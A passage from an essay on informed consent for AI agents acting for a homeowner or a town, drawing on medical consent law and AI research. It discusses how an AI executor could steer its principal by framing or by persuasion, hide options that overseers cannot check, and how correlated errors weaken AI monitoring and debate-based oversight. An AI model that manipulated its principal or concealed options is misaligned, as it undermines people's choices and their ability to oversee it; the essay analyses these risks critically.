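Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report similar concerns from a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They think asking for explicit consent to every decision would probably fail, as it has with cookie banners, which people have learned to dismiss. As one remedy, they discuss having an AI agent learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. For highly sensitive decisions, they suggest requiring the user to prove her identity rather than just click yes. They leave open where to set the threshold for asking.

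The expected path also has a weakness, because it depends on what the agent expects. An executor that was sure the owner would give up her piano room would count the hole in that room's floor as part of the path.

### What AI agents ask about

If a principal can answer only a few questions well, the executor has to pick the right ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that the number of possible questions is practically infinite. An assistant told to draw people at a table could ask what they are eating, or what wood the table is made of. The paper proposes to value each question by its expected effect on the result for the user, and trains models to ask the ones that improve it most.

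Models do not ask clarifying questions well without special training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given a vague request often settle on one reading and answer confidently and wrongly. Telling them to ask did not solve the problem, because they then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Li and colleagues train models with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the request was ambiguous enough to need a question.

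Training of this kind helps. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask valuable questions did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. It still went ahead without asking on about one vague instruction in seven. Some of the other methods compared asked questions at similar rates but differed considerably in how well they judged when a question was needed, so a high rate of asking is by itself only weak evidence that a method works well.

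*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 software tasks whose instructions lacked some information. The agent could ask a simulated user questions before it began. Extra questions wasted the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers filled the agent's context with irrelevant material. The simulated user could not grow tired or irritable, so the experiment probably understates the harm of asking a real user too many questions.

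*AM-Bench* (2026) has the most worrying result for the homeowner. It estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. The share of work completed rose by 15.4 percentage points when the user had left the goal unclear. When the unclear part was a constraint, or a limit on how to do the task, completion barely changed and compliance with the constraint rose by only 4.5 points. Protecting the pear tree is a constraint the homeowner never wrote down. An agent like these might find out where she wants the shower, build it properly, and still cut through the tree's roots.

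These studies mostly judge a question by whether asking it improves the result. By that measure, a question is wasted if the agent could have predicted the answer, even if it concerns the owner's piano room. Consent law would still require the agent to ask, so developers who want their agents to respect a principal's right to decide will have to reward something besides the result.

### True statements that change the answer

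Even an attentive owner who is asked the right question may answer differently depending on how the executor words it. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) showed this with cancer treatment in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others how many would be dead.

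| Stage | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

When the results were given as numbers of survivors, 18% of people chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. Ten deaths in 100 from surgery sound alarming beside none from radiation, whereas 90 survivors out of 100 sound nearly as good as 100. Doctors were no less susceptible to the wording than patients.

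Everyone in the experiment received accurate and complete figures, and a doctor could meet the patient standard with either set, but the wording still shifted about a quarter of the choices. The executor could influence the owner's decision about the drain in the same way. It can truthfully tell her either that the direct route saves £2,000 or that for £2,000 she can keep the tree her husband planted. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* similarly warns that consent documents written with AI may be complete and still frame the options unevenly.

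An executor can also argue for its plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research and practised for hours, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

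The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This complicates a rule requiring the executor to inform its principal, because giving her more facts may also make it more persuasive. Shorter messages would reduce both persuasion and overload, but they would give the executor more say over which facts she sees.

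Jenkins and colleagues warn that slight, persistent influence may be more dangerous than an overt attack because it builds up unnoticed. Such influence could work well on the homeowner, who hears about her drains only from the executor and probably has no firm opinion about them.

A request for consent is closer to the open conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The executor names the decision, recommends an option and gives its reasons, much as a good doctor would. If AI systems can persuade people better than championship debaters can in this way, an executor may well be able to persuade an undecided owner to agree to the lift.

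### Consent from someone whose answer can be predicted

The online essay *Consent across power differentials* argues that the stronger party can manipulate any sign that it is respecting someone's wishes, even without meaning to. In the essay's example, a babysitter knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, and ask for in each room, so by choosing the room, the babysitter more or less chooses the child's request.

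Suppose the executor has drafted three accurate messages about the piano room. It predicts that the owner is 90% likely to give up the room after reading the first, 60% after the second and 30% after the third. It has to send her something, and its choice of message will largely settle her answer. Picking at random would stop it from steering her, but whether she keeps the room would then depend on chance. It could try to pick the message that best reflects what she would want after careful thought, but it would then be relying on its own prediction of her wishes, which asking her was supposed to check.

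An executor's wording can sway an owner even when the executor does not intend it to. Jenkins and colleagues adopt a distinction between persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's ability to deliberate, and manipulation, which covertly undermines it. An executor that picked the 90% message to get its lift approved would be manipulating the owner. An executor that picked the same message because it was the shortest would not be manipulating her, but she would be just as likely to lose the room. If developers rewarded an executor whenever owners approved its plans, training would favour whatever wording won approval, even if nobody intended this.

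Doctors can also influence a patient's answer by how they explain a choice, but much less than an AI can. A doctor cannot rehearse a hundred versions of an explanation and estimate how a particular patient would respond to each. The better an AI becomes at predicting the person it serves, the weaker her agreement is as evidence that she had a real choice.

The essay's author suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power, and doubts that anyone can remove it completely. The author also stresses leaving people room to change their minds and to notice things that were not apparent when they agreed. For the homeowner, this could mean a week between approving the lift and the first cut in the floor, so that she can sit at her piano and talk to a friend. A week would weaken the effect of a clever message, but it would not give her any facts the message left out.

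### Larger questions, neutral formats and a second adviser

The figures from Claude Code are some evidence for asking fewer, larger questions. Users rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of single requests, so they seem to examine plans more closely. But plans may also just contain more to disagree with, and the figures don't show whether users rejected the right ones. In a plan, an executor can also bundle a loss with something the owner wants. If she has wanted a downstairs bathroom for years, she may approve a plan that includes one even though it would kill the tree. Listing each material loss on its own line, with a way to reject it separately, would reduce this risk, though the executor would still decide which losses to list.

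Asking less can also go wrong when people later discover what nobody told them. Perry and colleagues surveyed 508 American adults aged 40 to 75 about prescription drugs. Many said they had been "blind-sided" by side effects their doctors had never mentioned, and the researchers warn that this can erode patients' trust. An executor should make room for the important questions by dropping those about screws and paint, since the owner is unlikely to feel betrayed over such details.

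A neutral format would deal with some of the framing. The executor could give the numbers of survivors and deaths together, or state what the owner gains and loses under each bathroom layout in the same order and units. This should weaken the effect that McNeil and colleagues found, because each group in their experiment saw only half of the description. Somebody other than the executor could write the template, but somebody must still decide which layouts to compare and whether to list the tree as part of the garden or as something the owner's husband left her. A rigid template would also prevent the executor from adapting its explanation when the owner misunderstands, and adapting it is one of the better ways to help her understand.

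People can also learn to be on their guard, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a modest lesson helps. But an owner who discounted everything the executor told her would also ignore good advice, such as a warning that a floor is too weak for the lift.

A second adviser, such as another AI system or a human surveyor, could explain the plan to her and argue against it. Some evidence from medicine suggests that AI can help people understand what they are agreeing to. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025, including three randomised trials. Patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than patients who had a doctor-led consent discussion. With AI, consultations before vasectomies were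 also shorter, averaging 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6, and clinicians rated their patients' understanding higher.

These results are promising, but the evidence is weak. Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all three trials, and clinicians' impressions are a poor substitute for a test. Most of the systems are also well behind current ones. In one study, ChatGPT invented 37% of its references. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* concludes that current data do not support letting AI obtain consent by itself or direct the choice of treatment.

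The adviser in these trials also had an easier job than the homeowner's adviser would. It explained known procedures with known risks, and it did not have to contend with a more capable system trying to get a plan approved. If the homeowner's adviser had only the executor's description of the house, it would repeat any omissions in that description. If the same company had built both systems, they might overlook the same things. If the two disagreed, the owner might believe the more persuasive one, which could easily be the executor.

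The adviser would be most useful if it wrote the questions itself. It could inspect the garden and the executor's rejected plans, choose which losses to raise, and ask the owner to explain in her own words what she was giving up. The executor would then have much less control over her answer, but the adviser would have more, and she would need some reason to trust its wording.

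## An executor with no peers to judge it

A doctor who leaves something out of a consent discussion may later have to defend the omission to people who were not there. Other doctors testify about whether it was reasonable not to mention a treatment, and a judge or jury decides whether an undisclosed risk was material. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit called the jury, not Dr. Spence, the "final arbiter" of whether his silence was reasonable.

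The experts in *McCulloch* disagreed about the anti-inflammatory drug, but they understood the question. Hamblen and Burrows record that one of the family's own experts, Dr Weir, accepted that practice could vary when a patient reported no pain. The trial judge was not a cardiologist, but he could follow the reasons on each side, including the point that doctors could have taken steps to protect McCulloch's stomach from the drug.

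A human engineer could check most of the homeowner's plans in the same way. But suppose a superhuman executor considers ten ways to get her upstairs in old age and shows her only four. It drops the other six, including one that would have spared her piano room, because its model of the house predicts that they would crack the walls within fifteen years. No engineer can follow the model. Engineers might see nothing wrong with the option that spares the piano room, but that is weak evidence that it is safe if the executor predicts cracks much better than they do.

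The rule from *McCulloch* works badly here. If the responsible body of opinion must consist of engineers, they cannot honestly support or reject the executor's decision. If it may consist of AI systems, the executor could satisfy the rule by running a thousand copies of itself, which would all agree with it.

### Other AI systems as peers

The owner could instead consult AI systems from other companies. Their agreement is worth much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten AI judges, which they made by giving five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The judges picked the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted answers. To estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth, they used the formula

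n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and ten judges would count as ten. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.21, so their ten judges counted as about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Under the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. A majority of the three was still right 93% of the time, but once the owner has the first system's verdict, she learns little from the other two agreeing with it.

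*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Using a model with a different design may also do little to avoid shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the specialised decision models.

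Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. This is good advice when people can supply the trusted answers, but nobody could supply them for the executor's predictions about cracks. Kolt calls it promising but potentially perilous to have AI agents monitor other agents, because the monitors carry the same risks and may lead people to rely too much on the original agents.

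Human experts share errors too, which is why the Bolam test can excuse a whole profession for keeping quiet about a risk. But people have often discovered such errors later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the ether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon it. People have no such opportunity when an option is omitted. If the owner never hears about the design that spares her piano room, nobody will build it and find out whether the walls would have cracked.

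### Human experts with AI help

Engineers might still be able to act as peers if AI helped them understand the options. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people judging scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, arguing for a statement that might be false, did not help: accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Accuracy was highest with a weighted vote among several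 people, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are encouraging, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. But a reviewer who is right 58% of the time is a weak check on an executor, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Using a weaker AI model as the reviewer is not clearly better. After the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

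Debate may work better for omitted options than these figures suggest. If a second system argues that the owner should have been told about the design that spares the piano room, she learns about the design from that argument, even if she cannot tell who is right about the cracks. But the second system must first think of the design, and it may have the same blind spots as the executor.

People also find it hard to catch an AI's mistakes when they can see its suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small model now well out of date. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and combining its answers with people's raised this to only 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers improved people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Almost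 all of the clear improvement came when those suggestions included a correct answer. When they did not, the gain was not statistically significant.

The participants were not specialists, and an engineer would do better on questions about walls. However, a superhuman executor would make fewer mistakes that an engineer could recognise. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They were writing about AI systems that do safety research, but an executor trained on owners' approval could learn to leave out options that owners would not notice were missing.

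Splitting a hard judgment into easier parts might help. When Xu and colleagues did this with the questions that were hardest for the model, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on long reading passages but did not rise on tests of spotting deception. An engineer could check the executor's soil readings and the thickness of the walls and still not know whether its model combines them correctly.

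*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with four games, in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. These methods are also largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no leading AI company is documented as using them in production.

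### What a proof checker can certify

Some results need no expert judgment. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps and assumptions. Someone who trusts the checker can accept a proof without understanding it, even if a superhuman system wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues call mathematical proof a "crisp" task, meaning one with clear criteria for success, unlike "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree.

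A checker could settle some questions about the executor's omissions. It could certify that a beam will carry a given load under the standard formulas, or that no design in a defined set costs less than £80,000 at the listed prices. It cannot certify that the prices are right, that the formulas describe this house, or that the set contained every design worth considering.

The checker also can't certify that an option was not worth mentioning, because that depends on what the owner cares about. A formal rule could leave out something that matters to the owner. Suppose the executor drops a design whenever another is at least as good on cost, noise, floor area and risk of cracks, and better on one of them. The checker could verify that every omission followed this rule, but the omissions could include the bathroom layout that spared the pear tree, because nobody had put the tree on the list.

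Checking is still useful if it changes who has to justify an omission. Under *McCulloch*, the patient has to show that no responsible body of doctors would have left the treatment out. That is hard even with expert witnesses, and it would be impossible for the owner, who has none. It seems better for the executor to tell her about any option it leaves out unless somebody can check the reason.

The executor may have considered a million designs, so it could not describe each one. It could group them by what they would have let her keep. It could tell her in one sentence that some designs keep the piano room and that it rejected them all because it expects the walls to crack. She can't assess that prediction, but she may decide she would rather live with cracked walls than lose the room.

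### Choices nobody has faced

Even if the owner saw every option, somebody would have to judge which differences between the options mattered. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson left this to ordinary jurors because they needed no medical training to imagine life with paralysed legs. People have views about paralysis and blindness because they have met people who live with them, or have at least thought about what that would be like.

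A new technology does not always remove this knowledge. Irma Natanson's cobalt treatment was new, but a Kansas jury could understand the injury to her chest without any experience of cobalt. The executor can also often describe the results of an unfamiliar design in familiar terms, such as noise, lost rooms and money.

When the result itself is new, there may be no fact yet about what a reasonable person would find significant. Suppose the executor proposes a house that will make more of the owner's daily decisions as her memory fails. The house could follow her present tastes or keep adjusting to the ones she shows later. Some people might consider this the most important question in the plan, while others would treat it as a setting, like the temperature of the heating. Advance directives raise a loosely similar problem, but they usually concern a few medical decisions, and this house would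 make thousands of small ones over many years.

Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar, found in a survey that people place a reasonable amount of something between the average amount and the ideal amount. A choice that nobody has made before has no average to compare it with, so this way of judging what is reasonable has the same gap.

AI models could simulate lay opinion, which is otherwise expensive to collect. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced some surprising results, such as that people think a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a material lie does, even though they judge the material lie to matter more to the person deceived. Arbel also found that models are better at identifying what matters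 to people than at estimating how much it matters. An executor needs to do both, because almost any difference between two houses matters a little.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions built on Tobia's survey. The models' answers broadly tracked people's. When asked how much of the available medical detail a patient wants to hear from a doctor, the models gave answers that were on the whole neither higher nor lower than people's. But the models' answers generally varied less than people's did, and they leaned towards governments and companies. The median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the models' median was 90 days. People wanted a car maker to spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%.

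The uniformity of the simulated answers may be the greater problem for the executor. Asking the owner is most useful when reasonable people disagree, and a simulated public that nearly always gives the same answer would hide that disagreement. Simulation also helps least with the questions where the executor most needs it, because people have not yet discussed houses that make decisions for their owners, and Arbel suggests that models learn lay judgment from the same discussion that shapes people's own views.

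The owner may not have a settled view either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises psychological research, including work by Paul Slovic, in which people often construct a preference when asked instead of retrieving one they already had. They may prefer one option in a direct choice and then assign a higher number to the other. The paper treats choosing the first option in 75% of contexts as a weak but still informative preference. But recording a single answer as what the owner really wants would be misleading.

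The patient standard therefore gives the executor no clear answer, but a sensible default is that it should treat a choice as material, and raise it with her, when the choice is new and would affect much of her daily life. The executor could also let her live with each version of the house for a month while her memory is good. She would then have some experience to judge from, as people do when they think about blindness, although she cannot learn from a month at 70 what she will want at 88.

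### A test based on what this owner cares about

Robinson rejected a test based on each patient's own views because a patient's ideas about materiality "could hardly be known to the physician". The executor has an advantage over a doctor here, since it might know the owner's ideas very well if it has worked with her for months and can remember everything she has told it.

Robinson's reasoning supports a stricter rule for such an executor. He judged doctors by what they could foresee, so a professional who can foresee more should have to disclose more. The executor would have to raise anything its particular owner would consider significant, however unusual. The particular-patient test already comes close to this when an executor could discover nearly all of the owner's concerns. The lack of a lay baseline would also matter less under the stricter rule, because the executor would no longer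 have to rely on what people in general think.

Such an executor might also ease Robinson's worry about hindsight, because it could record its prediction of the owner's choice before starting work. A court could consult that record if something went wrong, but it should not be the only evidence, since it would come from the system whose conduct was in dispute.

The personal test should add to the reasonable-person test, not replace it. Otherwise the executor could also use its knowledge of her to consult her about fewer choices. If it concluded that she cared nothing about the piano room, it could turn the room into a lift shaft without mentioning it. British and Australian courts avoid this problem by applying both tests.

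### Whether prediction can replace asking

If the executor can predict what the owner would find significant, it can probably also predict what she would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes an objection to predictors that rely on a patient's age or race. That objection would not apply to the executor, because it would base its prediction on the owner's own values.

The executor might even serve her better by not asking. Her answer on a busy afternoon could be worse than the one she would give after a week's thought, and the executor might be able to predict the more considered answer. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, accepts a version of this argument for patients. If they value choosing only because it gets good results, and they think their doctor is better placed to judge and has their interests at heart, they should prefer to leave the choice to the doctor.

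But the owner would need some reason to believe the predictions, and the most direct way to test them is to ask her. Suppose the executor writes down its prediction before each of 20 questions and gets them all right. An executor with an error rate of 14% would do this about one time in twenty, so the test does not rule out that rate. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would have to answer about 300 questions, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The executor could build a record with other owners instead, but she may be less predictable than they are. As Lange points out, users cannot independently verify that a system is operating in their interests.

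Some choices also have no fixed answer to predict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences partly through their interaction with an AI system, so the system helps to produce the preferences it predicts. The owner might need to discuss the house that makes decisions for her, try it and change her mind before she has a settled view of it. If the executor acted on its prediction before then, it would be choosing her preference for her.

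Even if the predictions were accurate and the owner knew it, she could still have reasons to want the choice. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, begins by observing that it can matter a great deal morally whether an outcome resulted from a person's own choice. Walker draws on Scanlon to separate the good results of choosing from its other kinds of value. Patients may want to choose because the decision shapes their lives, although this would hardly apply to a choice between two very similar antibiotics. They may also value being able to choose, even if they do not intend to. Scanlon calls this further value "symbolic", and one way to understand it is that denying an adult a choice that other adults have can imply that she is not competent to make it.

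These reasons apply strongly to the piano room and barely to the plywood. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment is for adults who have lost the capacity to decide. An executor that replaced her answer with its prediction would be treating her as if she had lost that capacity. Even if it were certain what she would say about the room, it would still have to ask her, just as people who are certain their partners would agree to marry them still have to propose.

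In medicine, a waiver of informed consent has to come from the patient. The executor likewise should not skip a question because it predicts that the owner is tired of questions and would rather not hear this one. If it could, it could skip every question, because it would be predicting her waiver as well as her answer. It should instead ask her which kinds of decision she wants to leave to it, show her how often its predictions have been right, and let her change her mind. It can then rely on prediction for the decisions she has handed over, but it should still ask about the others, even when it is almost certain of the answer.

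## Choices that affect other people, and harms no court can undo

The homeowner may give up the pear tree because it is hers. If the new drain would flood her neighbour's cellar, her approval would not be enough, however well she understood the plan. A patient's authority has the same limit, because it comes from her right to decide what is done to her own body. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit called that right the "root premise" of its reasoning about disclosure.

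Berg (2012) lists three further reasons for requiring consent in *All for One and One for All*: people usually know their own interests best, patients who know what to expect notice problems sooner, and a society benefits when its members make their own decisions. But someone who decides for other people may not know their interests, and warning the decider about a danger does not prepare the others for it.

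Suppose the mayor of a town orders an executor to "protect our town from floods at the lowest cost". The executor can design walls that hold back every ordinary flood. But in a storm with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year, the river will spill over somewhere, and the heights of the walls determine where. One design costs £40 million and floods Millside, a district of 900 houses worth £150,000 each. Another costs £43 million and floods Parkside, which has 300 houses worth £600,000 each. Millside's houses are also worth less in total, at £135 million against £180 million. An executor that took "lowest cost" literally would choose the first design, which floods three times as many households as the second, and might never list this as an implicit decision.

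The sorting rule should identify the choice of which district floods as one for the mayor, because any reasonable mayor would consider it significant. But once the mayor had chosen, the rule would require nothing more of the executor. The mayor cannot consent for the people of Millside, just as a patient who needs a kidney cannot consent to the removal of her brother's.

The residents elected the mayor, and the law probably gives the office some power over public works, but that power is subject to budgets, hearings and possible legal challenges. Unlike a patient refusing an operation, a mayor may not flood a district on a whim.

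Asking every resident for consent would not work, because anyone in Millside could veto one design and anyone in Parkside could veto the other. When a patient refuses surgery, the surgeon does not operate, but if the town refuses both designs, the river will still flood somebody.

Kolt discusses the same difficulty for AI agents that serve many people. Agency law allows an agent with several principals to obtain consent from all of them, but Kolt considers this highly impractical, if not impossible, when there are thousands or millions. Kolt also warns that an agent loyal only to its user may act at everyone else's expense. A trustee with several beneficiaries may have to treat them impartially, and a similar duty would stop the executor from ignoring Millside, though it would not determine which district should flood.

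### Private choices and shared systems

The legal scholar Peter Schuck argues that the right to choose is strongest for the most private choices, which concern a person's own projects and self-conception and have little direct effect on others. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) applies this view to AI in hospitals. By Schuck's measure, the homeowner's decision about her piano room is about as private as a choice can be, and the mayor's decision about the walls is among the least private.

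Spector-Bagdady and London contrast two hospital tools. A patient can decide whether to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before she sees a therapist, but she usually cannot opt out of software that checks every patient's records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They argue that a hospital must have good evidence for both tools, and that a patient's consent cannot excuse a faulty one. Likewise, if the executor's model of the river is wrong, getting every household in Millside to consent to the walls will not prevent a flood.

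They also criticise the forms that patients must sign before a clinic will see them, since patients who refuse must go without care there. A town could similarly treat living in Millside as agreement to the flood plan, and that agreement would mean as little.

Some people who debate the risks of superintelligent AI argue that informed consent works well between individuals but is less useful for designing a whole system. Everyone in a national organ-matching scheme may have agreed to take part, but that doesn't settle whether the scheme should favour the patients who would gain the most years of life or give everyone an equal chance. On this view, a superintelligent AI is more likely to set up systems in which people may have to take part than to force them into things they obviously don't want. This seems right about the design of a system, but individuals still have choices within it, as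 when a patient at the top of the waiting list refuses a liver.

A shared system can also impose risks that are too small to be material to any one person. Few people would change their plans over a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. But if an executor imposes that chance on 5 million people, it should expect about 50 of them to die. The materiality test adds up the small risks to one patient but doesn't add up a risk across patients, so an executor that applied it to each person separately could decide to tell nobody about the risk.

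### How medicine decides for many people at once

Surgeons need a patient's consent to give her a new liver, but consenting doesn't get her one sooner. Transplant systems rank patients using published rules based on factors such as urgency and time spent waiting. As Berg explains, justice can limit who gets scarce medical resources, whatever individual patients prefer. A patient who thinks the rules are unfair can campaign to change them for everyone, but she can't exempt herself.

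With contagious diseases, one person's claim over her body can conflict with other people's claims over theirs. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination and a $5 fine for a man who refused it. Judge Cardozo did not cite *Jacobson* nine years later, when he wrote in *Schloendorff* that every adult has a right to decide what happens to his own body. According to *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic*, the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, requires free and informed consent to any health intervention (Article 5) but permits restrictions on that right to protect public health (Article 26).

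Berg denies that public health is a single, general exception to consent. An argument for vaccinating hospital staff without their consent may not justify doing the same to everyone, and a voluntary programme may reach more people than a compulsory one. Berg also argues that officials who are allowed to act without individual consent still owe people information. The residents of Millside should therefore be told about the plan even though they can't veto it, so that they can object, buy insurance or move.

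Fluoride in drinking water is a closer match for the flood walls. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* considers individual consent infeasible, because a whole area either receives fluoridated water or does not, and people keep moving in and out. The Council would judge such a measure by its balance of risks and benefits, by the role of consent where there is potential for harm, and by whether a less intrusive measure could achieve the same goal. Adding fluoride to salt or milk, for example, leaves people more choice. Parts of the UK had fluoridated their water for decades, yet the Council reports that a major review in 2000 found only weak evidence of benefits or harms.

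Officials also collect health data without asking each patient. *Ethical issues in public health surveillance* lists conditions that make this more acceptable. Officials should actually use the data, collect as little as they need, expect the benefit to outweigh the intrusion, and involve the public in the decision. Similar conditions in the flood case would require the executor to look for a design that floods a golf course instead of houses, even if it costs £46 million, and to let both districts help choose.

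Researchers who study a community may need its agreement as well as each participant's, because the results can affect members who never took part. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for research on diabetes, and researchers at Arizona State University also used it to study subjects including schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Findings about the tribe's origins concern all its members, including those who gave no blood. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment cites this case in slides that propose community review boards for environmental projects, modelled on research review boards. A board would decide whether a project was ethical and whether the community had freely consented in advance.

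Flood walls would be a natural subject for such a board, but somebody would have to decide who counts as the community. A board for the whole town might sacrifice Millside because its residents are outnumbered, while a board for Millside alone would probably choose to flood Parkside. The town could offer Millside the £3 million that the cheaper design saves, or about £3,300 per household. But for a £150,000 house that the flood would destroy, the average yearly loss is £750, so the payment would cover less than five years of losses. A public body could still decide that the cheaper design was fair, but it should have to defend that decision to Millside's residents.

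### A remedy that comes after the injury

Courts enforce the duty to disclose mainly by awarding damages, which they do only after someone has been harmed. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson wrote that failing to mention a risk, "however unpardonable", has no legal consequence unless the risk materialises and injures the patient. The patient must then show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have declined the treatment. If a surgeon hides a 1% risk from 1,000 patients, about ten will suffer the injury and may be able to sue. The other 990 or so also lose the chance to decide, but they can't recover anything.

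English courts ask what the particular patient would have done if properly informed, but they treat her answer with caution. *Informed consent and the temptations of hindsight* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2025) describes *Tosh v Gupta*, in which the judge drew on an earlier decision that called a patient's position after a serious complication "wholly artificial". If a reasonably informed patient would probably have chosen the surgery, the claimant needs some further evidence that she would have refused it.

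In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords relaxed the rule for a patient who could not say that she would have refused. Ms Chester had suffered from back pain for six years and wanted to avoid surgery. She told the neurosurgeon, Mr Afshar, that she had heard horror stories and wanted to know the risks. By her account, which the trial judge accepted, he replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. He operated three days later. The surgery carried an unavoidable 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He performed it competently, but it left her partly paralysed.

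Chester never claimed she would have refused the operation for good. The judge found that she would have postponed it to get other opinions, but could not tell what she would have decided after that. The risk would have been the same on another day or with another surgeon.

She won by three votes to two. Lord Steyn reasoned that if she had agreed to surgery later, she would probably have escaped injury, because the risk was so small. He was willing to make "a narrow and modest departure" from the usual rules of causation to protect her right to choose. Lord Hope feared that the usual rules would make the duty useless to the patients who might need it most, those who find the decision difficult and can't honestly say they would have refused.

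Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared Chester to a gambler who says he would have come back next week or gone to a different casino if he had known the odds at roulette. Lord Bingham thought it wrong to award potentially very large damages when nobody had shown that the surgeon's silence made the patient physically worse off.

The dissenters had the better argument about causation. Afshar's silence did not increase the risk, as Lord Hope admitted. But on their view, a surgeon could dismiss a patient's direct question and pay nothing, even after the injury she feared had happened. A modest payment for the lost choice would have suited the wrong better than damages for paralysis. Lord Hoffmann thought such a payment might be justified, but that the amount would be hard to set and the lawsuits would cost too much.

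Later judges have kept the exception narrow. Cashman explains that in *Duce* the Court of Appeal held that patients must still prove that a warning would have made a difference, at least by delaying the operation. Lord Justice Leggatt objected that negligence law traditionally protects people from careless injury, not their right to an informed choice, and suggested that the Supreme Court might reconsider *Chester*. According to Leitch, however, the dental patient in *Winterbotham* would also have won under the exception if her main argument had failed.

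### When damages come too late

*Chester* made it easier for patients to connect a surgeon's failure to warn them with an injury, but they must still be injured before a court can help. The people of Millside can't sue over flood damage until the storm arrives. If it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, there is about a 78% chance that it won't arrive in the next 50 years. By the time it does, the mayor may be dead and the company that supplied the executor may no longer exist.

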